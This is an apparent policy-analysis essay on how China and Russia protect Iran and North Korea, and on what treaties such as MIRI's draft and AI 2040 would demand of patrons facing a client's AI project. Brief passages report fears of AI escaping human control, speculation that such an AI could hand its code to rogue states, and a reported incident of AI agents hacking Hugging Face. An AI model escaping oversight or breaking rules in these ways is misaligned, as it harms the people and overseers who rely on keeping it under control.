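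Iran received little help in any case. Russia and China condemned the strikes and drafted a resolution calling for a ceasefire. China evacuated 3,125 of its citizens. Some people suspected that three cargo flights from China with hidden flight data were carrying weapons, but CNA thinks they were probably part of the evacuation. Putin offered to mediate and acknowledged Israel's security concerns, while his spokesman said the war would not affect Russia's talks with Washington. Former president Dmitry Medvedev hinted that other countries might give Iran nuclear weapons, but backed down after Trump rebuked him.

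The war that began on 28 February 2026 was a much harder test of Chinese and Russian support. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Ten days later, Gabuev and Umarov wrote that the attacks had brought the regime to the brink of collapse and that neither China nor Russia had offered tangible support (*Why Are China and Russia Not Rushing to Help Iran?*, 2026). Putin called the killing a "cynical murder" and promised "unwavering support" to Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned against "seeking government change" in Iran, according to The New Arab's *Why China and Russia are keeping out of the Iran war* (2026).

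Even their protection at the UN had limits. On 11 March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies and Jordan by 13 votes to none. Russia abstained, and neither it nor China used its veto. They would have lost no lives or equipment by blocking the text, but they would have angered governments with which both do a lot of business.

Iran has reportedly made at least one specific request since then, in early November, when Mojtaba Khamenei sent his security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, to Moscow with a personal letter asking Putin for the S-400, Russia's main long-range air defence system. Iran International's *Khamenei sent security chief to Moscow to seek S-400 air defenses* (2026) relays this from the *Telegraph*, which cited a senior Iranian official. The report did not include Moscow's answer. If the report is accurate, Iran was still asking for air defences in the ninth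 month of the war.

### What the patrons supplied

Russia's best-documented help to Iran is either civilian or older than the 2026 war. Before the war, Russia sold Iran trainer jets, attack helicopters, armoured vehicles and rifles, and bought more than $4 billion of Iranian weapons, mostly drones. Iran's imports of Russian grain rose by 70% in the first eight months of 2026, according to UNN's *Russia is helping Iran in its confrontation with the US and Israel*, which summarises a report in *Le Monde*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March that the Russians were "helping us in many different directions", but gave no details. Russia denies sending any military aid since the war began.

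Reports of secret Russian help contradict this denial. They come mainly from unnamed Western officials and from Ukrainians, who have an interest in exposing such help, but by December 2026 there were a lot of them:

- American and other Western officials said in the first weeks of the war that Russia was giving Iran the positions of American ships and aircraft, partly from its satellites.
- In April, Ukrainian intelligence said Russia was supplying detailed images of military sites across the Middle East.
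- In May the *New York Times* reported shipments of drone components across the Caspian Sea.
- In September the *Financial Times* reported Russian help with supersonic cruise missiles.
- In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian engineers were helping Iran build the RD-250, a Soviet engine suited to intercontinental missiles.

The Times of Israel's *Russia said assisting Iran with technologies for intercontinental ballistic missiles* lists most of these reports. The engine that Russia is reportedly helping Iran build for such missiles would be of no use to Iran in the present war. Iran first tested it in March 2025, so Russia may have begun helping before either war. According to Infokava's *Russia helping Iran build engine for intercontinental missiles, WSJ reports*, American officials have no evidence that Russia is sharing guidance systems or the means to protect a warhead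 on re-entry, and some think the Kremlin is in no hurry to share them.

Leaked factory documents also show that Russia set aside parts for 90 launchers for helicopter-fired missiles under a contract that was apparently with Iran. Production was due to finish by December 2025, but Teodoreanu (2026) notes in *Rusia a înarmat Teheranul cu lansatoare de rachete cu ghidaj* that the documents don't prove delivery.

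The evidence on China is thinner. Reuters reported in July that Iran had signed a contract worth $60 million to $70 million for 300 to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired air defence missile launchers, through a company in Hong Kong. Its sources expected the first shipment within weeks but warned that the schedule could change. China's foreign ministry called the report "completely groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say*. In September, according to the Indian site Moneycontrol, the *Wall Street Journal* reported record Chinese shipments of parts with both civilian and military uses. Al Majalla's *China and Russia's calculated backing of Iran* cites reports that China had given Iran access to its satellite navigation system, BeiDou, and radars designed to detect stealth aircraft. Private firms may have sent some of the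 parts without orders from Beijing, but access to BeiDou's military signals would need official approval.

Neither country sent forces to fight for Iran. Russia apparently kept its best air defences for itself. China's navy did not escort tankers through the American blockade, although the blockade cut off oil that Chinese refineries wanted. In November, after Trump threatened new strikes, Wang told an Iranian envoy that China supported Iran's sovereignty and security but insisted on a negotiated settlement, according to Tehran Times' *China reaffirms support for Iran’s sovereignty*.

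### Why neither went further

Many analysts say the war in Ukraine kept Russia from doing much more for Iran. Gabuev and Umarov think Russia needs all the S-400s, aircraft and missiles that would be useful to Iran. That is probably true of the S-400s, but what Russia can spare depends partly on its priorities. The eleven-government team that monitors the North Korea sanctions reported in May 2025 that Russia had given Pyongyang at least one Pantsir, a shorter-range air defence system. North Korea was sending Russia soldiers and shells, while Iran had become less useful because Russia now makes its own version of the Iranian Shahed drone. Chatham House says this reduces Russia's incentive to defend Tehran.

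The war in Ukraine also can't explain China's restraint. China is not at war and has one of the world's largest arms industries, yet it seems to have done less for Iran than Russia did.

Fear of a clash with the United States explains how both Russia and China behaved. Dawn's *Isolated and under fire* (2026) reported that Anna Borshchevskaya, a Russia specialist at the Washington Institute, said it would be "foolish" for Russia to confront the American military directly. Both governments also wanted to protect their dealings with Trump. Putin was negotiating with him over Ukraine, and Xi was preparing to receive him in Beijing. The same fear would explain why the reported help took forms that Moscow and Beijing could deny. They seem to have been willing to annoy Washington a little, as long as it could overlook what they did. Trump himself played down Russia's role, saying in October that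 it was doing "very little, if anything" for Iran.

Some of the reported help may have been a response to American support for Ukraine rather than an effort to benefit Iran. Gabuev and Umarov suggest that if Russia supplied targeting data, it could have been responding to the American intelligence that has helped Ukraine kill Russian soldiers. Ruslan Suleimanov, an expert quoted by *Le Monde*, thinks Moscow was signalling that it could support Iran more if Washington kept arming Ukraine.

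Another possible explanation is that Russia and China stayed out because they gained from the war. Russia certainly gained, but that doesn't show why it held back, because it would have profited from high oil prices whether it wanted the war or not. Its main export crude had fallen to about $40 a barrel before the fighting, and by some estimates it earned an extra €6 billion from fossil fuels in the first two weeks. Li-Chen Sim of the Middle East Institute told The New Arab that a long war would also leave fewer Western missiles for Ukraine. Al Majalla argues that Moscow would welcome a prolonged war provided the Iranian regime did not collapse. But on 9 March Putin gave Trump several proposals for ending the war, which he may have made for show.

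The explanation fits China poorly, because a long war does not suit Beijing. About 45% of China's oil imports normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and its exporters depend on customers abroad who can afford their goods. A short war might have suited Beijing, since the fighting tied down American forces and used up munitions that Washington might need in a conflict over Taiwan.

Finally, both patrons may have thought they could work with whoever governed Iran next. Borshchevskaya said that Russia would gain nothing from the regime's collapse, but that it was not tying its fate to the regime and would build relations even with a government aligned with Washington. A senior Russian source pointed to Syria, where Moscow kept its bases after its client fell. Gabuev and Umarov think any successor government in Iran would need China to buy its oil and supply it with technology.

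This explanation is more convincing for China than for Russia. A new Iranian government might want much less to do with Moscow, and Russia would also suffer if Iran broke apart and disorder spread to the Caucasus. Russia still did not fight to prevent these losses. Its confidence about a successor probably made it easier to stay out, but it stayed out mainly because it feared the United States.

### The price limit

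The worked example was about how much risk to the client a patron would accept to stop its weapons. In a war, the patron instead has to decide how much to sacrifice to keep the regime in power. The numbers below are again invented. C is how bad the patron thinks the regime's fall would be, and N is still fixed at 100. The benefit of each action is C multiplied by the reduction in the chance that the regime falls.

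| Action | Cost to the patron | Reduction in the chance of a fall | Benefit if C = 400 | Benefit if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto a panel | 1 | 1 point | 4 | 10 |
| Send arms or intelligence secretly | 10 | 5 points | 20 | 50 |
| Fight | 300 | 20 points | 80 | 200 |

Both patrons would use their veto and send help secretly, but neither would fight. Fighting is worth it only if C is above 1,500. A patron could therefore think the regime's fall ten times as bad as a continuing weapons programme and still let the regime fall. The refusal to defend Iran shows that there is a limit to what the patrons will do to keep a regime in power, but it doesn't show that nonproliferation matters more to either of them.

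Secret help is some evidence in the other direction, because on these numbers it is worth sending only if C is above 200, twice N. But that inference holds only if the patron sends the help to save the regime. If Russia mainly wanted to hurt the United States or to earn money, we can infer little about C from its help.

The record of the two wars implies that China and Russia put their own security and their dealings with Washington well ahead of the Iranian regime's survival. Russia also puts its war in Ukraine ahead of the regime's survival, but it probably still ranks that survival above nonproliferation. It voted against monitors while more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were unaccounted for, and it was reportedly helping with a long-range missile engine. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a secret trip to Russia by Iranian scientists who may have been seeking help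 with nuclear weapons work. Russia's apparent reluctance to share guidance and re-entry technology suggests that it still has some limits, though it may be holding the technology back to bargain with.

China's priorities are less certain. According to the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, Xi privately agreed with Trump in September 2026 that Iran must never have nuclear weapons, and China later passed on an American request to Tehran to help end the war. Fakti's *Bessent asks China to pressure Iran to end the war* notes that the claim about the message depends on one unnamed American official. Even if it is true, passing on a message demands as little of China as casting a veto. China has sacrificed very little either to save Iran's government or to stop an Iranian bomb, so we can't tell from its conduct in these wars which it values more.

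### Whether North Korea is different

China and Russia have both promised to defend North Korea, but neither has promised to defend Iran. Breaking such a promise would damage a patron's credibility, but both treaties with North Korea leave room for interpretation. In August 2017 the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in an editorial that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first and the United States retaliated, but that if the United States and South Korea tried to overthrow the government and change the political order in Korea, China would stop them. The editorial is not official policy, but it fits the wording of China's treaty with North Korea.

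Geography would probably influence a Chinese decision to intervene in Korea more than the treaty would. A war in Iran raised China's fuel bill, but a war in Korea could bring refugees, unsecured warheads and American soldiers to the Chinese border. China fought a war in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and suffered enormous losses. Its decision to stand aside in Iran is therefore not good evidence that it would do the same in Korea. But Chinese troops might enter to seize weapons sites or hold a strip of territory, and then replace Kim. Intervention would show that China wanted to protect its border, but not necessarily that it wanted to keep him in power.

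Russia's position is harder to predict. Its border with North Korea is short, and it has little to spare while fighting in Ukraine. However, North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia, and Moscow would find it hard to get such help again if it abandoned Kim in his own war. Russia's treaty with North Korea lets it take its own laws into account, so it could send only equipment and still claim to have honored the treaty.

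The United States has more reason to hesitate before attacking North Korea, which has about 60 nuclear warheads, than a country with none, so China and Russia can promise to defend Kim with less risk of having to do it. If war came anyway, those warheads would make joining it far more dangerous. Kim can also see that Iran's partnerships with both countries did not save its supreme leader. That gives him another reason to keep his weapons and to doubt any security guarantee China or Russia might offer in exchange for them.

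## What joint action against a client state's AI project would ask of its patron

China and Russia have had to decide how far to go against North Korea's nuclear warheads and Iran's uranium enrichment. No patron is known to have faced the same decision over a client state's AI project, meaning a protected state's attempt to build or run AI that the great powers consider dangerous enough to stop, so there are proposals to examine but no votes or vetoes. Three of the proposals stem from the fear that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, could escape human control or give one government overwhelming power.

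### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. They think a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest competitor caught up.

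The draft bans using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train an AI system, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent superintelligence in states that stay outside the agreement. The NPT imposes no such duty, so a permanent member of the Security Council does not violate it by vetoing sanctions on a proliferator. A similar veto would arguably violate the MIRI draft.

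A patron could still protect its client under the draft treaty. China and the United States would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which takes all its active decisions by consensus. Those decisions include whether to approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours, so Beijing could block an inspection of a client that had joined. A client outside the treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors. The draft encourages parties to help detect projects in such states but does not require them to, so a patron could withhold what it knew.

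Neither council member could stop the other from using force, however. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. That party should first try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council, unless time is too short. The council reviews the action only afterwards. If a ruling against the action also needed consensus, Washington could block one against an American strike. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper action or treat it as aggression. In return, the attacker may not use the action to change the regime or occupy territory.

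Russia's position would be weaker than China's. Russia would not start with a seat on the council, although the council can expand. Russia could veto action in the UN Security Council, but not an inspection or a protective action under the treaty.

MIRI's answer to the objection that states outside the treaty could build superintelligence anyway is to reward states for joining, for example with access to the coalition's computers, and penalise those that stay out. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good historical examples, because most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on North Korea and opponents repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. It does not mention that both countries had patrons that weakened the sanctions. North Korea also got the bomb, which makes it an awkward model for a treaty meant to prevent even one failure.

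### Deterrence and a negotiated slowdown

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang rely more on threats than on a treaty. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and they think fear of this could restrain the superpowers. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

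Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation plan for "rogue actors", which they define as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect the files that contain trained models. In their summary of the strategy, they justify this by an interest that all nations share in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. A shared interest is plausible for terrorists, but less so for pariah states, which may have powerful patrons. Russia, for example, gets soldiers and shells from North Korea. The summary describes how superpowers would deter one another and keep AI from rogue actors, but does not address a rogue actor that a superpower protects.

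The third proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", which the project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The nonprofit's 2025 forecast had warned of disaster, as Axios' *First look* (2026) noted when the new scenario came out in July. In the scenario, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres.

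In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo says the deal starts with two countries but later takes in every state that has a major AI programme or makes an important part of the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments would move those chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project running on smuggled chips from the remaining 1.5% could not keep pace with the open projects. His argument is more convincing while the open projects are advancing than during the five-year pause, when a slow project could catch up.

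Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments about a particular project, as the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out. In one episode of the scenario, a training method becomes unacceptable because most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. A co-author of the plan replied that governments would have to "muddle through" case by case, and that this would still be better than the present situation. For a client state, the outcome could then depend on how much influence its patron is willing to use.

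Plan A's final threat is that the United States and China can each destroy the other's computing power, but would lose their own as a result. This threat seems badly suited to a small project in a third country. Neither government would want to wreck both economies over a few thousand chips in Iran, and each would know that about the other.

### What North Korea and Iran have

Neither North Korea nor Iran is publicly known to have a frontier AI project, meaning one at or near the level of the world's most capable systems. Their known work is much more modest. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. In September 2025, he called for faster development of the technology. Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Google's security researchers reported in January 2025 that hackers working for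 both governments had used its Gemini chatbot, so both already had some access to foreign AI.

Neither government publishes a reliable account of its computing power. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Iran unveiled in 2021, had an official speed of 560 trillion operations a second. A single H100 chip can do about 989 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the H100's figure is for less precise arithmetic, but it shows roughly how far Iran's best-known machine was from the clusters of many thousands of chips that train leading models. Iran may have bought better equipment since. Outsiders would probably notice a very large data centre in either country but could easily miss a room with a hundred chips.

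### Three ways a client could get computing power

A client could use its patron's chips or data centres. China makes some AI chips, so it could ship them to Iran or let Iranian engineers use machines in China. Russia has no comparable industry and would mostly pass on chips it had bought. When a client relies on its patron's hardware, the patron has the most control and would find it hardest to deny knowing about the project.

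The client could also smuggle chips or make its own. A working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. China is a far bigger market than North Korea or Iran, but the estimate shows that large-scale smuggling is possible.

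Even the low end of that range would be useful to a client. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to do 10^24 operations. Ten thousand of them, working together as efficiently, would need little more than a day. They could do the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in about five days, not counting failed attempts and experiments. R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, is now well behind the frontier. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $310 million before any smuggler's markup, and either government could probably afford that.

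Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A client state would find it much harder to make AI chips than to smuggle them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. China has struggled for years to reproduce this supply chain, and North Korea or Iran would have little chance of doing so without a great deal of Chinese help.

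Better software could eventually make up for some of the missing hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the length of the pause in Plan A, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243. Work that now takes 16 H100s two years would take the same chips three days. A client with few chips probably could not make such progress alone, because testing new methods also takes computing power. But it could use research that others published or its spies stole. This is why the MIRI draft bans teaching, funding or publishing prohibited research as well as selling chips.

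Finally, a client could rent computers abroad, probably through a front company. The data centre's owner can cut off such a customer, so stopping the project may depend less on the patron than on the owner and the host country's government. The MIRI draft does not forbid renting to outsiders, but it would have inspectors monitor the machines. Scher and colleagues would consider a complete ban if monitoring proved insufficient.

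### The list of demands

The table sets out what the patron would have to do in each case.

| Step | Patron's chips or data centres | Smuggled or home-made chips | Computers rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold supply | Stop sales, repairs and access | Arrest smugglers; refuse chipmaking equipment and expertise | Close front companies and stop its own firms from acting as go-betweens |
| Admit inspectors | Open its own data centres and sales records | Press the client to open suspected sites | Share company and payment records with the host country |
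| Vote for sanctions | Penalise the client and perhaps its own suppliers | Restrict the client's purchases, then perhaps its wider trade | Blacklist the front companies |
| Tolerate sabotage or force | Accept damage to equipment it supplied, or even to sites on its own soil | Accept an attack on the client's territory | Accept interference with the rented machines if the host will not act |

Withholding supply would probably be the easiest of these steps for China. Unlike an oil cut-off, it would not stop the client's army or leave its people hungry, so it carries little risk of bringing down the regime. China would lose some sales, but it could use the chips at home. Policing smugglers would take more effort and hurt some Chinese traders. Beijing might also worry that the client would turn to Moscow, though Russia would have few advanced chips to offer.

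Inspections would mainly require the patron to give up secrecy. If a client's project ran in a Chinese data centre, Americans would want to look inside. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval before any training run of more than 10^22 operations, and the treaty's technical staff can examine the run's code and data. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but these might not satisfy a suspicious rival. If the chips were in the client's own country, inspectors might instead find out who had smuggled them in. Russia has already ended one panel that could have documented its dealings with North Korea.

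The risk to the patron would depend on how broad the sanctions were. A ban on chips and chipmaking equipment would be much like the early bans on centrifuge parts, which did not threaten the client's government. If that failed, the next step would be pressure on the rest of the economy. For North Korea, this would fall almost entirely on its trade with China, and the strongest measure left would be cutting its crude oil supply, which Beijing declined to do in 2017. The patron would then face the same risk as before that its client would collapse.

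Tolerating force would be the hardest demand to reconcile with existing promises. The MIRI draft would have China agree in advance that a proper strike on a North Korean data centre was not aggression. To make that consistent with its 1961 defence treaty with North Korea, Beijing would have to claim that a limited strike did not amount to war, or change one of the two agreements. North Korea might respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, however limited the attacker's aims.

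Iran has no such treaty with either patron. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for protective actions. China and Russia stayed out of that fighting, but the MIRI draft would require them both to stay out and to refrain from sanctions or other reprisals. A strike could kill Chinese or Russian technicians at the site, and it would show the patron's other clients how little they could rely on its protection.

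### Clients of the United States

China could make the same demands of Washington. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend heavily on American protection, and both are building large data centres. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually meant to draw 5 gigawatts. That November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each allowance is more than 2,000 times the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would leave uninspected. Neither country is known to be building superintelligence, but both will have far more of the necessary hardware than North Korea or Iran is known to have.

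American policy is to sell more AI technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI computing power to most countries, but the Trump administration rescinded the caps. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), its AI Action Plan instead calls for offering foreign buyers packages of American hardware, models and software, partly to displace rival nations' products. Withholding chips from a Gulf state would go against that policy and cost American companies a lot of business. The buyer might also turn to China, although any joint agreement would commit China to refusing.

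Inspections would also be awkward, because American companies plan to use some of the Gulf data centres, and Chinese inspectors checking on an Emirati project could learn about American work. The most difficult demand would be for the United States to accept Chinese sabotage of a site that it had approved and American companies had equipped. The MIRI draft offers an alternative, in which a Gulf state that joined could keep its chips, subject to inspection.

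### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI. They met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

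After Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. As of early October, the two sides had agreed to talk but had not announced any limits on AI development or any inspections. This resembles the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues would start with, but it falls well short of their treaty.

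The announcements did not commit either government to act against a project in a third country. Washington could still use the incident channel to raise such a project with Beijing, for example by asking about a suspicious cluster of chips in Iran. But the talks include only the United States and China, not Russia, which also protects Iran and North Korea.

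## Whether a patron would agree, premise by premise

If China and Russia treat a client's AI project as they have treated North Korea's warheads and Iran's uranium, joint action against it will probably stop short of anything that might bring the client's government down. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The patron fears the fall of its client's government more than it fears the client's AI project.
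2. The measures that would stop the project would endanger that government.
3. Other powers cannot stop the project without the patron's consent.
4. The patron gains nothing from the project, so only fear for the client holds it back.

If all four premises are true, the patron will block or weaken the measures even though it wants the project to end. The argument extrapolates from nuclear cases to a situation that no government is known to have faced, so the evidence for each premise is mostly indirect. Writers on AI treaties have debated parts of the argument, usually without patrons and clients in mind.

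If any of the first three premises is false, the patron might agree, or its refusal might not matter. If the fourth is false, agreement becomes less likely, because a patron that profits from the project has a reason to protect it whatever happens to the client's government.

### Whether the patron fears the regime's fall more than the AI

A North Korean warhead mainly threatens the countries that Kim Jong Un might use it against. If the warnings about superintelligence are right, it would threaten China too, wherever someone built it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control of a sufficiently capable one. A client that controlled such a system would no longer need a patron. An AI that escaped onto the internet could do harm in China, so Kroenig's argument that an Iranian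 bomb would barely affect China doesn't apply to AI.

A client might also acquire a dangerous system that it could not have built itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI trying to escape human control could send its code and engineering instructions to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". This is speculation, but his description of those governments fits North Korea quite well.

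Fear of this kind could change the patron's choice. In the worked example, the patron with C = 1,000 chose mild pressure when N was 100. Here, N measures how bad the patron thinks it would be for the AI project to continue. If N rises to 1,000, the patron's expected losses are 950 under mild pressure, 800 under heavy and 550 under extreme. It then chooses extreme pressure and accepts a 20% chance of collapse, though it fears collapse as much as before. The patron would choose extreme pressure at any N above 375, so it can do so while fearing the AI project less than collapse.

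The patron has to believe in the danger before a disaster proves it. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before they negotiated the NPT. Nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss it as science fiction. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, argues that threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects prevent a race only if the main governments already believe in the danger and expect their rivals to act on it.

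A small disagreement about probability can reverse the policy. Suppose the patron thinks an AI catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as its client's collapse, or 20,000 on the same invented scale, and that the project could do no other harm. N is then 20,000 multiplied by the patron's estimate of the chance that the project causes a catastrophe. At 0.5%, N is 100 and the patron chooses mild pressure; at 5%, N is 1,000 and the patron chooses extreme pressure. It would switch from mild to heavy pressure at just over 1%, and from heavy to extreme at about 1.9%.

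Nobody can measure such a probability to within a few percentage points. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on every technical fact about a project and still reasonably want opposite policies.

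Smaller accidents might persuade governments before a disaster does. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. China also seems to be paying more attention to AI safety. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that is optimistic about cooperation, notes that Beijing's output of national standards for AI safety in the first six months of 2025 equalled its total for the three years before.

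On 10 November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the new dialogue between the US and China to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

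This is some progress since mid-2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to halt its own AI development. But if fear of superintelligence does not lead a government to slow its own companies, it is unlikely to risk a client's collapse to stop a much weaker project.

A patron would also have a decent argument for waiting. While American and Chinese companies are building stronger systems, a client's project probably adds little to the total danger. It would add more if the leading countries halted, because the client could then catch up. N should therefore be low before a treaty and higher once one is working. Nobody has tested this inference, but it suggests that a patron's refusal today would be a poor guide to its behavior during a halt.

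Even a patron that believed in the danger might not act. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seemed worse. A Chinese leader could similarly take the danger from a North Korean project seriously and still fear American troops in a collapsed North Korea more.

### Whether stopping the project would endanger the regime

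A chip cut-off would starve nobody, so if the project depends on chips, a patron may be able to stop it without much risk to the client's government. Suppose a chip cut-off carries the same 1% risk of collapse as mild pressure but has a 45% chance of ending the project. For the patron with C = 1,000, the losses are:

| Measure | Collapse | Project ends | Neither | Loss if N = 100 | Loss if N = 1,000 |
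|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pressure | 1% | 5% | 94% | 104 | 950 |
| Heavy pressure | 5% | 20% | 75% | 125 | 800 |
| Extreme pressure | 20% | 45% | 35% | 235 | **550** |
| Chip cut-off | 1% | 45% | 54% | **64** | **550** |

A patron that fears AI no more than it feared the nuclear weapons should choose the cut-off, because its loss would be 64 instead of 104. Only a patron that fears the AI project more than the regime's collapse would do better with extreme pressure. On these numbers, China could keep ranking North Korea's survival first and have a good reason to stop North Korea's AI project.

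The 45% figure is the doubtful one, because bans on centrifuge parts were also unlikely to topple a regime, and North Korea built its enrichment plants despite them. Chips may be different because they are much harder to make than centrifuges and a large project needs thousands of them.

The China Focus essay uses three conditions for effective economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, and it must have no other source at a similar price. The demand must also be small enough for the target to accept, because "no amount of economic pain" will make a state give up something it considers essential to its existence. A Chinese chip cut-off against North Korea would easily meet the first condition and, for now, probably the second. Whether it would meet the third depends on how much Kim values AI.

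AI currently seems useful to Kim Jong Un but not essential. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes how North Korean IT workers use it to get remote jobs under false identities. One worker copied an interviewer's questions into a chatbot and read out the answers. The wages help pay for weapons, ports and other projects that strengthen the regime. Hackers use AI to write malicious code, and the article predicts that the government will use it for more surveillance at home. But the article also finds that North Korea usually adapts other people's technology instead of developing its own.

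Few of these uses need thousands of advanced chips. A Human Rights Foundation newsletter describes possible advances in North Korean surveillance AI even though the country apparently can't obtain such chips. It also mentions a Chinese model, nearly as good as the leading American ones, that anyone with suitable hardware can download. A chip cut-off could at most prevent large-scale training. It would therefore do the regime little harm, but it would also leave much of its AI work intact.

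Kim could come to see AI as a guarantee of his survival, as he already sees his nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every warhead. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such capabilities. If Kim shared this fear, he might decide he needed his own AI to protect his 60 or so warheads. He could then see a Chinese refusal to supply chips as helping the Americans to disarm him.

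A client that feels betrayed can turn to another patron. North Korea has changed patrons before, though not entirely by choice. PISM's *Strategic Opportunism* recounts that Russia could not remain the country's main economic partner after the Cold War, and China took over. North Korea has already approached Russia about working together on AI, but a former South Korean diplomat cited in The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) says Russia can't make the necessary high-performance chips itself. Kim would therefore struggle to replace Chinese chips with Russian ones, but he could still punish Beijing by moving closer to Moscow in other ways.

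That possibility could easily outweigh the benefit of a cut-off. In the table with N at 100, the cut-off improves on mild pressure by 40. If the patron values the client's alignment at 400, a 10% chance of losing it would cancel that gain. If another supplier also reduced the cut-off's chance of success to 10%, the loss from a cut-off would be 99 before counting the alignment, and a 1.25% chance of losing the client would be enough to make mild pressure better.

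China's relations with Russia have already slowed its AI diplomacy. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Joe Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the one-sentence agreement that people should control nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. He attributes this partly to Chinese suspicion of American proposals and partly to Russia's opposition to similar language elsewhere, which meant the talks would expose a difference between Moscow and Beijing. A joint cut-off of a client that Russia also protects would expose a much bigger difference.

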